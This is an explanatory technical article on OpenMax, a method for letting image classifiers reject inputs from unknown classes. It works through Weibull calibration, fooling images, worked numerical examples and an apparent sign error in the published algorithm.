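# OpenMax: estimating the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class

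## Why a classifier needs an unknown class, and what OpenMax adds

OpenMax lets an image classifier answer "unknown" when an input belongs to none of the classes it learned. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced it as a replacement for softmax, the formula most neural classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. OpenMax works on an already trained network. It adds an "unknown" class and computes that class's probability from the distance between the network's output for the input and its outputs for the training images.

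OpenMax was an early attempt to handle unknown inputs, and the problem remained open. Four years later, its co-author Terrance Boult surveyed the field with Cruz and colleagues in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019). They still judged existing techniques "genuinely insufficient" for such inputs, above all in deep networks.

### From an image to a probability

AlexNet, the network that Bendale and Boult used, is a stack of layers. The first takes in the pixels of a photograph, and each later layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. The numbers that enter the last fully connected layer are the deep features, a compressed description of the image. That last layer multiplies them by learned weights and produces one score per class, the logit. AlexNet learned 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it produces 1,000 logits. OpenMax measures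 its distances in this list of logits, which its inventors call the activation vector. (They also call the layer "penultimate", because they count softmax as the last.)

Softmax then converts the logits v₁ to v_N into probabilities:

P(class j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + … + e^(v_N))

The denominator makes the N probabilities sum to 1 for every input, so the known classes receive all the probability even when the input belongs to none of them. The formula also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

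Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, cat and horse, and a clear photograph of a dog gives the logits 10, 7 and 6. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. A photograph of a raccoon, which doesn't look much like any of the three, gives the logits 4, 1 and 0, each six lower than the dog's. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the probability of "dog" is again 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.936. Softmax has removed the information that the raccoon was a weaker match, which was present in the lower logits.

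### Known classes, unknown classes and open space

A known class is one that the classifier learned to recognise in training. An unknown class, like the raccoon, is absent from training but can appear at test time. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Ordinary "closed-set" classification assumes that every input belongs to a known class. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the task its first formal definition. In one of the paper's examples, a biologist wants to recognise a single species of fish. Anything else that the camera might capture is a negative example, and nobody can collect a representative sample of so many possibilities.

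Their definition rests on the notion of open space, the region far from any training example. A support vector machine, a widely used classifier at the time, separates classes with a plane in its simplest form and labels everything on one side of it "dog". The training dogs occupy a small patch of that half-space. The rest is empty and endless, and a raccoon that lands in it becomes a dog. Open space risk is the risk of assigning a known label to inputs far from all training data, and Scheirer and colleagues expressed it as a ratio:

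open space risk = (volume of open space labelled "dog") / (total volume labelled "dog")

If a classifier labels ten units of volume "dog" and eight of them lie far from every training dog, its open space risk is 0.8. A classifier could bring this risk to zero by accepting only points right beside its training examples, but it would then reject most new dogs as well. Under the definition, the classifier should therefore minimise a weighted sum of open space risk and ordinary error on the training data.

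The ratio's inventors offered it as only one possibility, and it does not specify how far from the training data an input must be to count as open, or in which space to measure that distance. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) drew a ball of fixed radius around each training example and counted everything outside the balls as open. For OpenMax, they measured distance between the network's activations rather than between pixels.

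Softmax has the same defect as the half-space. Raising the largest logit always raises the probability of its class, however large the logit already is. In the toy classifier, logits of 40, 1 and 0 would give "dog" a probability within 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, even if no photograph of a dog had produced a logit above 12.

### Uncertain is not the same as unknown

The simplest remedy is to reject the input if its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold such as 0.9. Bendale and Boult described this as "rejecting uncertain predictions, rather than rejecting unknown classes". In the toy classifier, a blurred photograph that could be a dog or a cat might produce the logits 9, 9 and 4, which give probabilities of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. The threshold rejects this photograph even though the animal belongs to a known class, but accepts the raccoon, whose highest probability is 0.936. *Recent Advances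 in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) makes the same distinction between two research fields. Work on classifiers with a "reject option" assumes that every test input comes from a known class and rejects the uncertain ones, while open-set recognition allows for inputs from unknown classes.

A threshold could still work in practice if networks tended to spread probability thinly over many classes when given unknown inputs. With 1,000 classes, the top probability can fall as low as 0.001. Bendale and Boult held that this happens for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. Much of their case against the threshold came from "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but networks classify with near certainty.

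Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images for AlexNet and for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. They had hoped the images would be recognisable. Their evolutionary algorithm mutates images at random and keeps, for each class, the image that has so far received the highest probability. One version mutates pixels independently, producing images that resemble television static. The other uses a small network to generate images with stripes, symmetries and repeated motifs. Against LeNet, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median over its 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. Patterned images raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations, close to the figure for natural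 photographs.

Their leading explanation describes the problem of open space in different terms. A network trained to tell classes apart divides the whole input space among them, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the region that class's training examples fill. An image in that region and far from any boundary gets a high probability, however little it resembles the training data.

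Nguyen and colleagues tried training networks with an extra class for fooling images. After 15 rounds of retraining LeNet, with fooling images making up a quarter of the training set, evolution still produced new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. One round of retraining AlexNet cut the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had evolved with the same kind of pattern generator, into the extra class, because it had learned the generator's style. Such a class guards against unknowns that resemble its training examples. Bendale and Boult argued that no training set can contain examples of every unknown, so the unknown class in OpenMax has no training examples.

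Fooling images are weaker evidence about ordinary unknown inputs. An algorithm finds them by searching for images that score high, so they show that confident errors exist but not how often a photograph of an unfamiliar object causes one. An illustration in the 2016 conference version by Bendale and Boult shows both kinds of input side by side. Each number is the probability of the known class named in its row.

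| Image | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| Real baseball | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fooling image for "baseball" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rocks (unknown class), scored as "baseball" | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Real hammerhead shark | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Fooling image for "hammerhead" | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Another fish (unknown class), scored as "hammerhead" | 0.25 | 0.10 |

OpenMax removes the fooling images completely. It was hardly needed for the rocks and the fish, because a softmax threshold of 0.5 would have rejected both and kept the two real photographs. OpenMax even raised the score for the rocks slightly. An unknown species of shark may also produce activations too close to those of a known shark for OpenMax to detect it by distance, so OpenMax keeps a threshold on uncertainty as a second test.

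Any fixed threshold trades missed unknowns against wrongly rejected knowns, so many comparisons use a measure that does not depend on a threshold, such as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random known input is scored as more known than a random unknown input. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The table gives eight pairs of one real photograph and one other image. Softmax ranks the real photograph higher in the four pairs with rocks or fish and lower in the four with fooling images, so its AUROC is 4/8 = 0.5. OpenMax ranks the real photograph higher in all eight and scores 1. Without the fooling images, both methods score 1. Six images chosen for an illustration cannot show how well OpenMax works in general, but they do show that the choice of unknowns can change the result of a comparison.

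### Where OpenMax came from, and its two stages

Before OpenMax, *Meta-Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2010) used the scores of a recognition system, such as a face or fingerprint matcher, to predict whether it had failed on a given image. The method fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the top non-matching scores, and treated a best score that was an outlier from the fit as a sign of success. Open-set support vector machines followed. The 1-vs-set machine of 2013 added a second plane, which narrowed the region labelled "dog" from a half-space to a slab. A summary of the work at Boult's university, the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs, lists two successors from 2014, the W-SVM and the PI-SVM, which use probabilities that fall with distance from the training data. These scaled poorly to many classes. Bendale and Boult's nearest non-outlier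 method compared each input with the average of each class and rejected it if it was too far from all of them. OpenMax combines those class averages with the Weibull fit, but treats an outlier as a sign of failure, because here an outlier is an input too far from the class that the network chose.

OpenMax is calibrated once, after training. For each known class, it averages the activation vectors of the correctly classified training images and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances from that average. At test time, the network computes its logits as usual. For each of the top-ranked classes (ten in the original experiments), OpenMax measures the input's distance from the class average, uses the Weibull fit to estimate the probability that the input is an outlier, and removes a corresponding share of that class's logit. The sum of the removed amounts becomes the logit of the unknown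 class, and softmax is then applied to the known and unknown classes together. OpenMax rejects the input if the unknown class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below the uncertainty threshold. If OpenMax removed three quarters of the raccoon's "dog" logit and left the other two logits unchanged, the logits would be 1, 1 and 0 for the known classes and 3 for the unknown class. The probability of "dog" would drop from 0.94 to 0.10, and the probability of "unknown" would be 0.76.

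## Calibration: class means and Weibull fits to the largest distances

OpenMax's calibration produces a mean and a Weibull fit for each known class. Bendale and Boult set it out as Algorithm 1.

For each known class j, the steps are:

1. Pass the training images of class j through the network, and keep those for which class j gets the highest logit.
2. Average the activation vectors of the kept images. The result is the mean activation vector (MAV), written μ_j.
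3. Measure the distance from each kept image's activation vector to μ_j.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the η largest distances, where η is the tail size. The fit gives three numbers: a shift τ_j, a scale λ_j and a shape κ_j.

If the kept images are x₁ to x_n and v(x) is the activation vector of image x, steps 2 and 3 in symbols are:

μ_j = (v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(x_n)) / n

d_i = ‖v(x_i) − μ_j‖

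Bendale and Boult (2016) give the counts for one ImageNet class, n01440764 (tench, a freshwater fish), in *OSDN*, the code they released with the paper. AlexNet correctly classified 1,224 of the 1,300 training images. The 20 of these farthest from the mean, or 1.6%, formed the tail. The other 1,204 affect the fit only through their contribution to the mean.

### Why the distance uses every logit

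In the released files, the mean for the tench has a value for each of the 1,000 classes, so OpenMax averages the whole logit vector. Read literally, the pseudocode would average only the logit of class j, a single number per image.

OpenMax keeps the logits for all classes because those of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a great white shark raises the logit for "great white shark" and also those for other sharks, whales and large fish, but has little effect on those for birds or baseballs. Bendale and Boult hypothesised that most classes have a fairly consistent pattern of logits, which the mean activation vector (MAV) represents as one point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

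Bendale and Boult rejected two simpler quantities. Softmax probabilities were unsuitable for a Weibull fit because softmax has already renormalised the scores. The logit of the winning class alone cannot identify a fooling image, because fooling images also score high for that class.

The three-class classifier from the previous section shows why the distance should include the other logits. Suppose the mean for "dog" is (10, 7, 6), in the order dog, cat, horse. An image with the logits (10, −5, −5) has the same "dog" logit as the mean, and softmax gives it a probability above 0.99999, but its distance from the mean is √(0² + 12² + 11²) = 16.3. Its probability is higher than the real dog's 0.936 only because its cat and horse logits are lower, which shrinks the denominator of softmax. Bendale and Boult suspected that this explains the large regions of very low activation in many fooling images.

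The raccoon, with logits (4, 1, 0), had the same softmax probability as the dog. Its distance from the dog mean is √(6² + 6² + 6²) = 10.4, so the distance reflects the difference in overall logit level that softmax removes.

An input that passes this test must score high for one class and also have roughly the right scores for the 999 others. Bendale and Boult argued that this greatly narrows the space of possible fooling images. The argument is strongest for images built only to raise one score, like the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. An attacker who knew the class means could also minimise the distance to the target class's mean when searching for an image.

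OpenMax is less reliable when classes are similar. Bendale and Boult discussed adversarial images, which are photographs with nearly invisible changes that make a network misclassify them. If the changes make the network label a hammerhead shark "scuba diver", the other logits still look like those of a shark, so the image lies far from the scuba diver mean. But if the new label is "great white shark", the logits are close to that class's mean and OpenMax will miss the change. In the paper's supplement, Bendale and Boult mapped the distance between every pair of class means and reported that most of OpenMax's misclassifications occur among such fine-grained categories.

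### Why only correctly classified images count

At test time, OpenMax checks an input's distance to a class mean because the network ranked that class near the top. Calibrating on images for which the class ranked first nearly matches this condition, but the match is exact only for the class ranked first at test time. When "cat" ranks second for a photograph of a dog, OpenMax compares the photograph's distance to the cat mean with the distances of photographs for which "cat" ranked first. Bendale and Boult used the same calibration for a class at any of the top ranks and mentioned separate calibrations for different ranks as a possible extension.

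Misclassified images could also badly distort the fit. AlexNet got 76 of the 1,300 tench images wrong. In each of them, some other class had a higher logit than "tench", so many would probably lie far from the mean. The tail holds only 20 images, so misclassified ones could fill it entirely. The Weibull distribution would then describe the network's mistakes, and an input would have to lie farther from the mean before OpenMax treated it as an outlier.

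An example from Bendale and Boult shows how such an image arises. The photograph is labeled "agama", a kind of lizard, but it also contains a jeep, and "jeep" gets the highest score. OpenMax rejects the image as an agama. When Bendale and Boult cropped the photograph to each object, OpenMax accepted one crop as a jeep and the other as an agama. Calibrating by label alone would treat the full photograph as an ordinary agama image and might place it in the tail.

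However, excluding misclassified images removes some genuine but unusual members of the class, so the tail understates how much the class varies. The remaining images also come from the training set, which a network usually fits more closely than new photographs. New tench photographs may therefore lie farther from the mean than the training ones did, and more than 1.6% of them may fall in the tail or beyond it.

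### Where one mean may fall short

OpenMax represents each class by a single mean, but photographs of the same class can look very different. A baseball on a desk appears with different objects than one leaving a pitcher's hand, and the network may give high scores to different related classes too. A shark seen from the side looks little like one with its jaws open. Bendale and Boult called the single mean a "first approximation" and left models with several means per class to future work.

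They defended it by arguing that a network that recognises objects regardless of viewpoint should produce similar logits for all views. Even where the views differ, the open jaws of one shark resemble those of another, so the logits of related classes should rise together in both views. They presented this as intuition and did not measure it.

A single mean can represent a class poorly when the class's logits form separate clusters. Suppose half the training dogs were photographed indoors and have the logits (10, 8, 2), while the other half were photographed outdoors and have (10, 2, 8). Their mean is (10, 5, 5). Every dog is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 away from it, while an unknown animal with the logits (10, 5, 5) is at distance zero, even though no training dog produced those values. With a separate mean for each setting, the distance to the nearest mean would be zero for every dog and 4.2 for the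 unknown animal.

*MeROS*, a PyPI package that Ryan Sfeila released in 2024, implements this extension. It groups each class's activation vectors with K-means, a standard clustering method, and can choose the number of groups with a statistical criterion. It then fits the Weibull distribution to each image's distance from the nearest group centre. Sfeila reports that his changes helped on an audio recognition task. Because he gives no figures and also changed how OpenMax uses the fit at test time, his report is weak evidence about the value of extra means on their own.

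The package's documentation describes another possible problem with using distances to a mean. Members of a class may gather at a characteristic distance from the centre, which would make a very small distance unusual. This happens easily in high-dimensional spaces. If 1,000 logits varied independently around their means with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all images would lie between 30 and 33 units from the mean and none would lie close to it. Real logits are correlated, which weakens the effect. But Algorithm 1 models only the upper tail of the distances, so it treats an input much closer to the mean than any training image as an excellent match.

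### Ten crops, each with its own mean

Caffe, the software that ran AlexNet in these experiments, takes five overlapping crops of each photograph, from the four corners and the centre, and adds a mirror image of each. It passes all ten crops through the network, which gives ten lists of 1,000 logits per photograph, and averages the ten softmax outputs to get the final probabilities. Bendale and Boult call the crops "channels", a word that elsewhere in computer vision usually refers to colours or to feature maps inside a network.

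The calibration computes a separate mean and Weibull fit for each combination of class and crop, so OpenMax compares a corner crop of a new photograph with the same corner of the training photographs. For the tench, the file of means has 10 rows of 1,000 numbers, and the file of distances has 10 rows of 1,224. A photograph can be in the tail for one crop and not for another, for instance if only one crop cuts off the fish's head.

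For all of ImageNet, this takes 10,000 means, containing 10 million numbers in total, and 10,000 Weibull fits, each to 20 distances. Bendale and Boult released the means and distances because computing them took so long.

### Euclidean, cosine and combined distance

The released files contain three distances for each image. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

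Euclidean(v, μ) = √((v₁ − μ₁)² + (v₂ − μ₂)² + … + (v_N − μ_N)²)

cosine(v, μ) = 1 − (v₁μ₁ + v₂μ₂ + … + v_Nμ_N) / (‖v‖ × ‖μ‖)

The main experiments used a weighted combination of the two, which the code calls "eucos". With a weight w on the Euclidean part, it has the form:

combined(v, μ) = w × Euclidean(v, μ) + cosine(v, μ)

The table gives the Euclidean and cosine distances of three inputs from the dog mean (10, 7, 6).

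| Input | Logits | Softmax for "dog" | Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 10.4 | 0.16 |
| Dog mean doubled | (20, 14, 12) | 0.997 | 13.6 | 0.00 |
| Other logits lowered | (10, −5, −5) | 1.000 | 16.3 | 0.79 |

The middle row shows why Bendale and Boult distrusted cosine distance alone. Doubling every logit leaves the angle unchanged, as does multiplying them all by any other positive number. The region within a given cosine distance of the mean is therefore a cone that extends arbitrarily far from the training data, and accepting everything in it would leave open space risk unbounded.

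Adding Euclidean distance to cosine distance bounds the cone of accepted inputs. Cosine distance is never negative, so any input with a combined distance of at most t must lie within a Euclidean distance of t / w from the mean, where w is the weight on Euclidean distance. In practice, the choice of distance made little difference, and the combined distance performed only slightly better than the other two on ImageNet.

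The weight matters because Euclidean distance has no upper limit, while cosine distance cannot exceed 2. If w were 1, the raccoon's combined distance would be 10.4 + 0.16, and the cosine part would contribute less than 2% of it. Bendale and Boult describe the Euclidean part as normalised but do not give its weight in the paper. One later implementation, PyTorch-OOD (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*), lets the user set it.

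### From distances to a Weibull distribution

OpenMax fits a distribution to each class and judges a distance by that class's own largest training distances, because logits have no common scale across classes. If training tenches lie up to 40 units from their mean and training dogs up to 10, a single limit of 25 would reject many tenches and accept as dogs many animals that are not. Bendale and Boult's earlier nearest non-outlier method could use one limit for all classes because a separate learning step had first put the features on a common scale.

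The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the fitted Weibull distribution is:

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) / λ)^κ) for d > τ, and F(d) = 0 otherwise

F(d) is the fitted probability that a distance in the tail is at most d. OpenMax uses it as the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for the class. Statistics manuals such as OriginLab's *Weibull Fit* give the complement, 1 − F, known as the survival function.

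Each parameter has a direct meaning:

- The shift τ is the distance at which the curve starts. Below it, F is zero.
- The scale λ sets how far the curve stretches. At d = τ + λ, F is always 1 − 1/e = 0.632, whatever the shape.
- The shape κ sets how the tail thins out. If κ is 1, the chance that a distance ends just beyond d, given that it has reached d, is the same everywhere. If κ is above 1, that chance grows with d, so very large distances are rare. If it is below 1, the chance shrinks, and a few distances may be far larger than the rest.

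OpenMax uses a Weibull distribution because of a result from extreme value theory. The largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only a few types of distribution, and the Weibull type applies to quantities that have a finite limit. Meta-recognition had already used the distribution for recognition scores, and OpenMax extends it to distances between activation vectors.

That extension is an assumption. The theory describes the limit for very large samples, whereas OpenMax uses the 20 largest distances from a sample of about a thousand. Bendale and Boult also report no test of how well the Weibull curve fits those distances. Their evidence for the fit is indirect and comes from how well OpenMax rejects unknown inputs.

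### What FitHigh does to the distances

Algorithm 1 passes the distances to FitHigh, a function in libMR, a meta-recognition library by Boult, Scheirer and others. The library's PyPI documentation describes FitHigh as the function for data in which "larger is better", and FitLow as the one for "smaller is better". These labels suit recognition scores, where a high value means a good match. A large distance means a bad match, but OpenMax still uses FitHigh because it needs to model the large distances.

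Before fitting, libMR shifts the data by a constant and reverses the sign where necessary. It stores these transformations with the fitted model so that it can apply them to a new distance at test time. In Algorithm 1, τ is the shift parameter. The documentation does not give the size of the shift. According to the notes to the released code, the results differ slightly from those of wblfit, the equivalent MATLAB function.

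Fixing the shift in advance leaves only the scale and the shape to estimate. Estimating all three parameters at once can fail. As MathWorks' *three parameter weibull distribution* explains, the Weibull density rises to infinity at the shift when the shape is below 1. The likelihood can then grow without limit as the shift approaches the smallest data value, and the resulting fit is useless.

### A worked fit

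Suppose the toy classifier was trained on 300 dogs that it classifies correctly, and the tail size is 5. The tail is then 5 / 300 = 1.7% of the class, close to the share in the tench example. Let the five largest distances from the dog mean be 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and let the shift be 5. The shift must be less than the smallest tail distance because the fit takes the logarithm of each shifted value. Subtracting the shift leaves 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

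Maximum likelihood, the usual method, chooses the shape and scale that make these five values most probable. The shape is the κ that solves this equation, where the sums run over the shifted distances x₁ to x_η:

Σ(x_i^κ × ln x_i) / Σ(x_i^κ) − 1/κ = (1/η) × Σ ln x_i

The right-hand side is 0.957. Trying κ = 2 makes the left-hand side 0.865, which is too low, and κ = 2.3 makes it 0.959, which is slightly too high. The solution is κ = 2.294. With the shape known, the scale follows from a formula that Docs.rs' *rs-stats 3.0.0*, the documentation of a statistics library, also gives:

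λ = (Σ(x_i^κ) / η)^(1/κ)

The shifted distances raised to the power 2.294 average 16.5, so λ = 16.5^(1/2.294) = 3.39. The fitted curve for dogs is F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − 5) / 3.39)^2.294).

The raccoon is at a distance of 10.39, so the fraction (10.39 − 5) / 3.39 is 1.59. Raising this to the power 2.294 gives 2.90, so F = 1 − exp(−2.90) = 0.94. The table compares this value with F at other distances. Its last column shows the same calculation without a shift, for which the best fit has a shape of 6.49 and a scale of 8.60.

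| Distance from dog mean | Position | F with a shift of 5 | F without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Below the tail | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 6 | Nearest dog in the tail | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 8 | Middle of the tail | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Farthest training dog | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 10.39 | Raccoon | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 12 | Well beyond the tail | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shift changes the values of F slightly but not its overall shape. F stays near zero for almost the whole class, climbs steeply within the tail and approaches 1 beyond it. Well past the farthest training example, F barely increases with distance.

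### What F and the tail size mean

Because the fit uses only the tail, F does not give a distance's rank within the whole class. An F of 0.5 means that an input is farther from the mean than about half of the tail. For the tench, that is ten of the 20 tail images, and the other 1,204 are nearer still. With n kept images and a tail size of η, and a shift near the start of the tail, the share of kept images nearer than a distance d inside or beyond the tail is roughly:

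share nearer = 1 − (η / n) × (1 − F(d))

For the tench, 99.2% of the images are closer to the class mean than the distance at which F = 0.5, and 99.9% are closer than the distance at which F = 0.95, which leaves about one image farther out.

F is also not the probability that the input belongs to an unknown class, although OpenMax uses it in much that way. That probability depends on how often unknown inputs occur, which the calibration does not measure. Suppose the network labels 100,000 images "tench", new tenches are spread like the training ones, and every unknown input lies beyond the middle of the tail. If 100 of the images are unknown, about 816 real tenches will also lie beyond that point, so only 11% of the images there are unknown. If half of the 100,000 are unknown, the share rises to 99%, but F is the same in both cases.

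Bendale and Boult considered rejecting an input whenever F exceeds a fixed threshold, chosen, for instance, so that 90% of the training data have almost no chance of rejection. They decided against it because the right threshold depends on unknown inputs that nobody has seen. OpenMax instead reduces a class's logit by an amount that depends on F.

The tail size determines where that reduction begins. Raising η from 20 to 50 for the tench would put 4.1% of its images in the tail. The tail would start nearer to the mean, so F would begin to rise at a smaller distance and OpenMax would reject more inputs, both unknown and known. Bendale and Boult saw this trade-off when they varied the tail size, and settled on 20.

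A larger tail also makes the fit more stable. By the standard large-sample formula, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.78κ / √η, which is 17% of κ for 20 distances and 11% for 50. But the extra distances are less extreme, so the extreme-value argument applies less well to them.

Because η is a number of images rather than a percentage, the same η covers a larger share of a class with fewer correctly classified images. Twenty images are 1.6% of the correctly classified tenches, but would be 4% of a class with 500 correct images and 20% of a class with 100. For a class that the network often misclassifies, OpenMax will therefore start to reduce the logit at distances that are fairly ordinary for that class.

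## Test time: moving activation from the top classes to the unknown class

For each new image, OpenMax uses the class means and fitted curves to calculate how much of the top classes' logits to move to the unknown class. Bendale and Boult describe this stage in Algorithm 2.

### The steps of Algorithm 2

Let class i be the class with the i-th highest logit for the image. Let d_i be the distance from the image's activation vector to the mean of class i, and let F_i be the curve fitted for that class.

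1. Give every class a weight ω_i of 1.
2. For each of the α top-ranked classes, replace this weight with ω_i = 1 − ((α − i) / α) × F_i(d_i).
3. Multiply each logit by its weight: v̂_i = ω_i × v_i.
4. Add up the amounts removed. The sum is the unknown activation: v̂₀ = (1 − ω₁)v₁ + … + (1 − ω_N)v_N.
5. Apply softmax to the N + 1 revised logits: P(class j) = e^(v̂_j) / (e^(v̂₀) + e^(v̂₁) + … + e^(v̂_N)).
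6. Reject the image if the unknown class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below ε. Otherwise, return the class with the highest probability.

The weight in step 2 is a corrected version. The published formula reverses the effect of distance, for reasons given after the worked example.

The factor (α − i) / α is the rank weight. With α = 10, it is 0.9 for the top class, 0.8 for the second and 0 for the tenth, so OpenMax changes only nine logits. Bendale and Boult weakened the revision at lower ranks because they expected F to be meaningful only for the first few ranks. A photograph of a dog should lie far from the cat mean, so a high F for "cat" is weak evidence that the photograph shows something unknown. Some reimplementations use other rank weights.

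The revision leaves the sum of all the logits unchanged, because the unknown class receives what the known classes lose. With AlexNet, OpenMax computes the probabilities separately for each of the ten crops, averages the ten sets of 1,001 probabilities, and then decides whether to reject the image.

### A worked example

Suppose the dog, cat and horse classifier gives a photograph the logits 8, 5 and 1, and α is 3. The rank weights are then 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

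In the near case, the photograph lies close to the dog mean and far from the other two, with F = 0.02, 0.95 and 0.99. In the far case, F for "dog" rises to 0.90 and the other values stay the same. The photograph has the same logits in both cases, but the dog mean differs because the cases represent two classifiers that produced different logits for their training dogs.

In the near case, the weight for "dog" is 1 − 2/3 × 0.02 = 0.987, which reduces its logit to 7.89. The weight for "cat" is 1 − 1/3 × 0.95 = 0.683, which reduces its logit to 3.42. "Horse" has a rank weight of 0, so it keeps its logit of 1 even though its F is the highest. The unknown class receives 0.11 from "dog" and 1.58 from "cat", for a total activation of 1.69.

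In the far case, the weight for "dog" drops to 1 − 2/3 × 0.90 = 0.4. Its activation falls by 4.8 to 3.2, so the unknown activation is 4.8 + 1.58 = 6.38.

| | Dog | Cat | Horse | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 8 | 5 | 1 | none |
| Softmax probability | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.001 | none |
| Near case: revised logit | 7.89 | 3.42 | 1 | 1.69 |
| Near case: OpenMax probability | 0.986 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
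| Far case: revised logit | 3.20 | 3.42 | 1 | 6.38 |
| Far case: OpenMax probability | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.004 | 0.911 |

OpenMax accepts the photograph as a dog in the near case and rejects it as unknown in the far case. In the near case, it gives "dog" a higher probability than softmax does, because the revision subtracts 0.11 from the "dog" logit but 1.58 from the "cat" logit, which widens the gap between them. The unknown activation is too small to offset this.

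The same steps apply to the raccoon from the earlier sections, whose logits were 4, 1 and 0. The Weibull fit for dogs gave it an F of 0.94, so OpenMax moves about 2.5 of its "dog" logit to the unknown class. It can also move at most a third of the "cat" logit of 1. The probability of "unknown" is therefore between 0.6 and 0.7, whatever the fit for cats gives, and OpenMax rejects the raccoon.

### Why the printed weight is reversed

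In the notation used here, line 3 of the published Algorithm 2 computes the weight as:

ω_i = 1 − ((α − i) / α) × exp(−(‖x − τ_i‖ / λ_i)^κ_i)

The exponential is the survival function, 1 − F, which is close to 1 for an image at the start of the tail and approaches 0 far beyond it. The printed formula therefore removes the most activation from a class when the image fits that class well. The table shows the results of both versions for the worked example.

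| Case | F for "dog" | Corrected: dog | Corrected: unknown | Printed: dog | Printed: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.02 | 0.986 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.566 |
| Far | 0.90 | 0.038 | 0.911 | 0.925 | 0.001 |

With the printed weight, OpenMax rejects the photograph that resembles the training dogs and accepts the one that doesn't.

The surrounding text in the paper supports the correction. Bendale and Boult wrote that the core of their rejection estimate is the "Weibull CDF probability" (F) of the distance between the input and the class mean, and that the weights scale this probability. A later extension of the method, *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017), describes the recalibration the same way.

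The published results also fit only the corrected form. With the printed weight and α = 10, a photograph close to the baseball mean would lose nine tenths of its "baseball" logit to the unknown class, so the real baseball in the earlier illustration could not have kept its probability of 0.94.

The reversal also appears in the proof of the paper's theorem, where Bendale and Boult state that 1 − ω decreases with distance. This holds for the printed weight but not the corrected one. Since 1 − ω is the share of a logit that goes to the unknown class, it has to increase with distance for OpenMax to reject distant inputs.

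The 2016 conference version, by Bendale and Boult, repeats both the printed weight and the explanation that contradicts it. The notes to their released code identify compute_openmax.py as the script that computes the probabilities, but refer readers to the paper for details. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also reprints Algorithm 2 with the same exponential.

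In the PyPI documentation for MeROS, Ryan Sfeila says his package departs from Algorithm 2 because of "apparent inconsistencies/errors/typos" in the paper. In agreement with the correction, he treats a large F as a sign that the input is far from the class and should lose activation. MeROS also penalises inputs that are unusually close to the mean.

Algorithm 2 also contains smaller errors. Line 3 subtracts the shift τ, a single number, from the image x, and leaves out the class mean. Subtracting τ_i from the distance ‖v(x) − μ_i‖ would fit the explanation. The last two lines omit the hat that distinguishes OpenMax's probabilities from softmax's. Taken literally, they would select the answer from the softmax probabilities, which have no unknown class.

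### The result depends on where the logits have their zero

This subsection and the next derive consequences from the corrected algorithm that Bendale and Boult did not report.

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, as *The Z-loss* (2016), a paper on training classifiers, also notes. OpenMax lacks this property because it multiplies logits by weights. For example, a 60% reduction subtracts 4.8 from a logit of 8 but nothing from a logit of 0.

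Suppose we subtract 8 from every bias in the network's last layer. All logits fall by 8, for both training images and new photographs, so the class means fall by 8 too. The Euclidean distances to the means don't change, and neither do the Weibull fits or the values of F. Softmax still gives "dog" a probability of 0.952. The next table shows OpenMax's output in the far case for this and other constants.

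| Constant added | Logits | Softmax: dog | OpenMax: dog | OpenMax: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | (16, 13, 9) | 0.952 | 0.001 | 0.983 |
| 0 | (8, 5, 1) | 0.952 | 0.038 | 0.911 |
| −4 | (4, 1, −3) | 0.952 | 0.224 | 0.684 |
| −8 | (0, −3, −7) | 0.952 | 0.659 | 0.255 |

Subtracting 8 cuts the probability of "unknown" from 0.911 to 0.255, and OpenMax now labels the photograph "dog" unless ε is above 0.659. The "dog" logit is now 0, so its weight has no effect, and OpenMax gives the same probabilities for a typical dog (the near case) as for an outlier (the far case).

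Negative logits reverse the penalty. After the subtraction, the "cat" logit is −3, and multiplying it by 0.683 raises it to −2.05. The unknown class receives the difference, −0.95, which makes it less likely. If the top logit, "dog", is also negative, a larger distance from the dog mean raises the revised "dog" logit.

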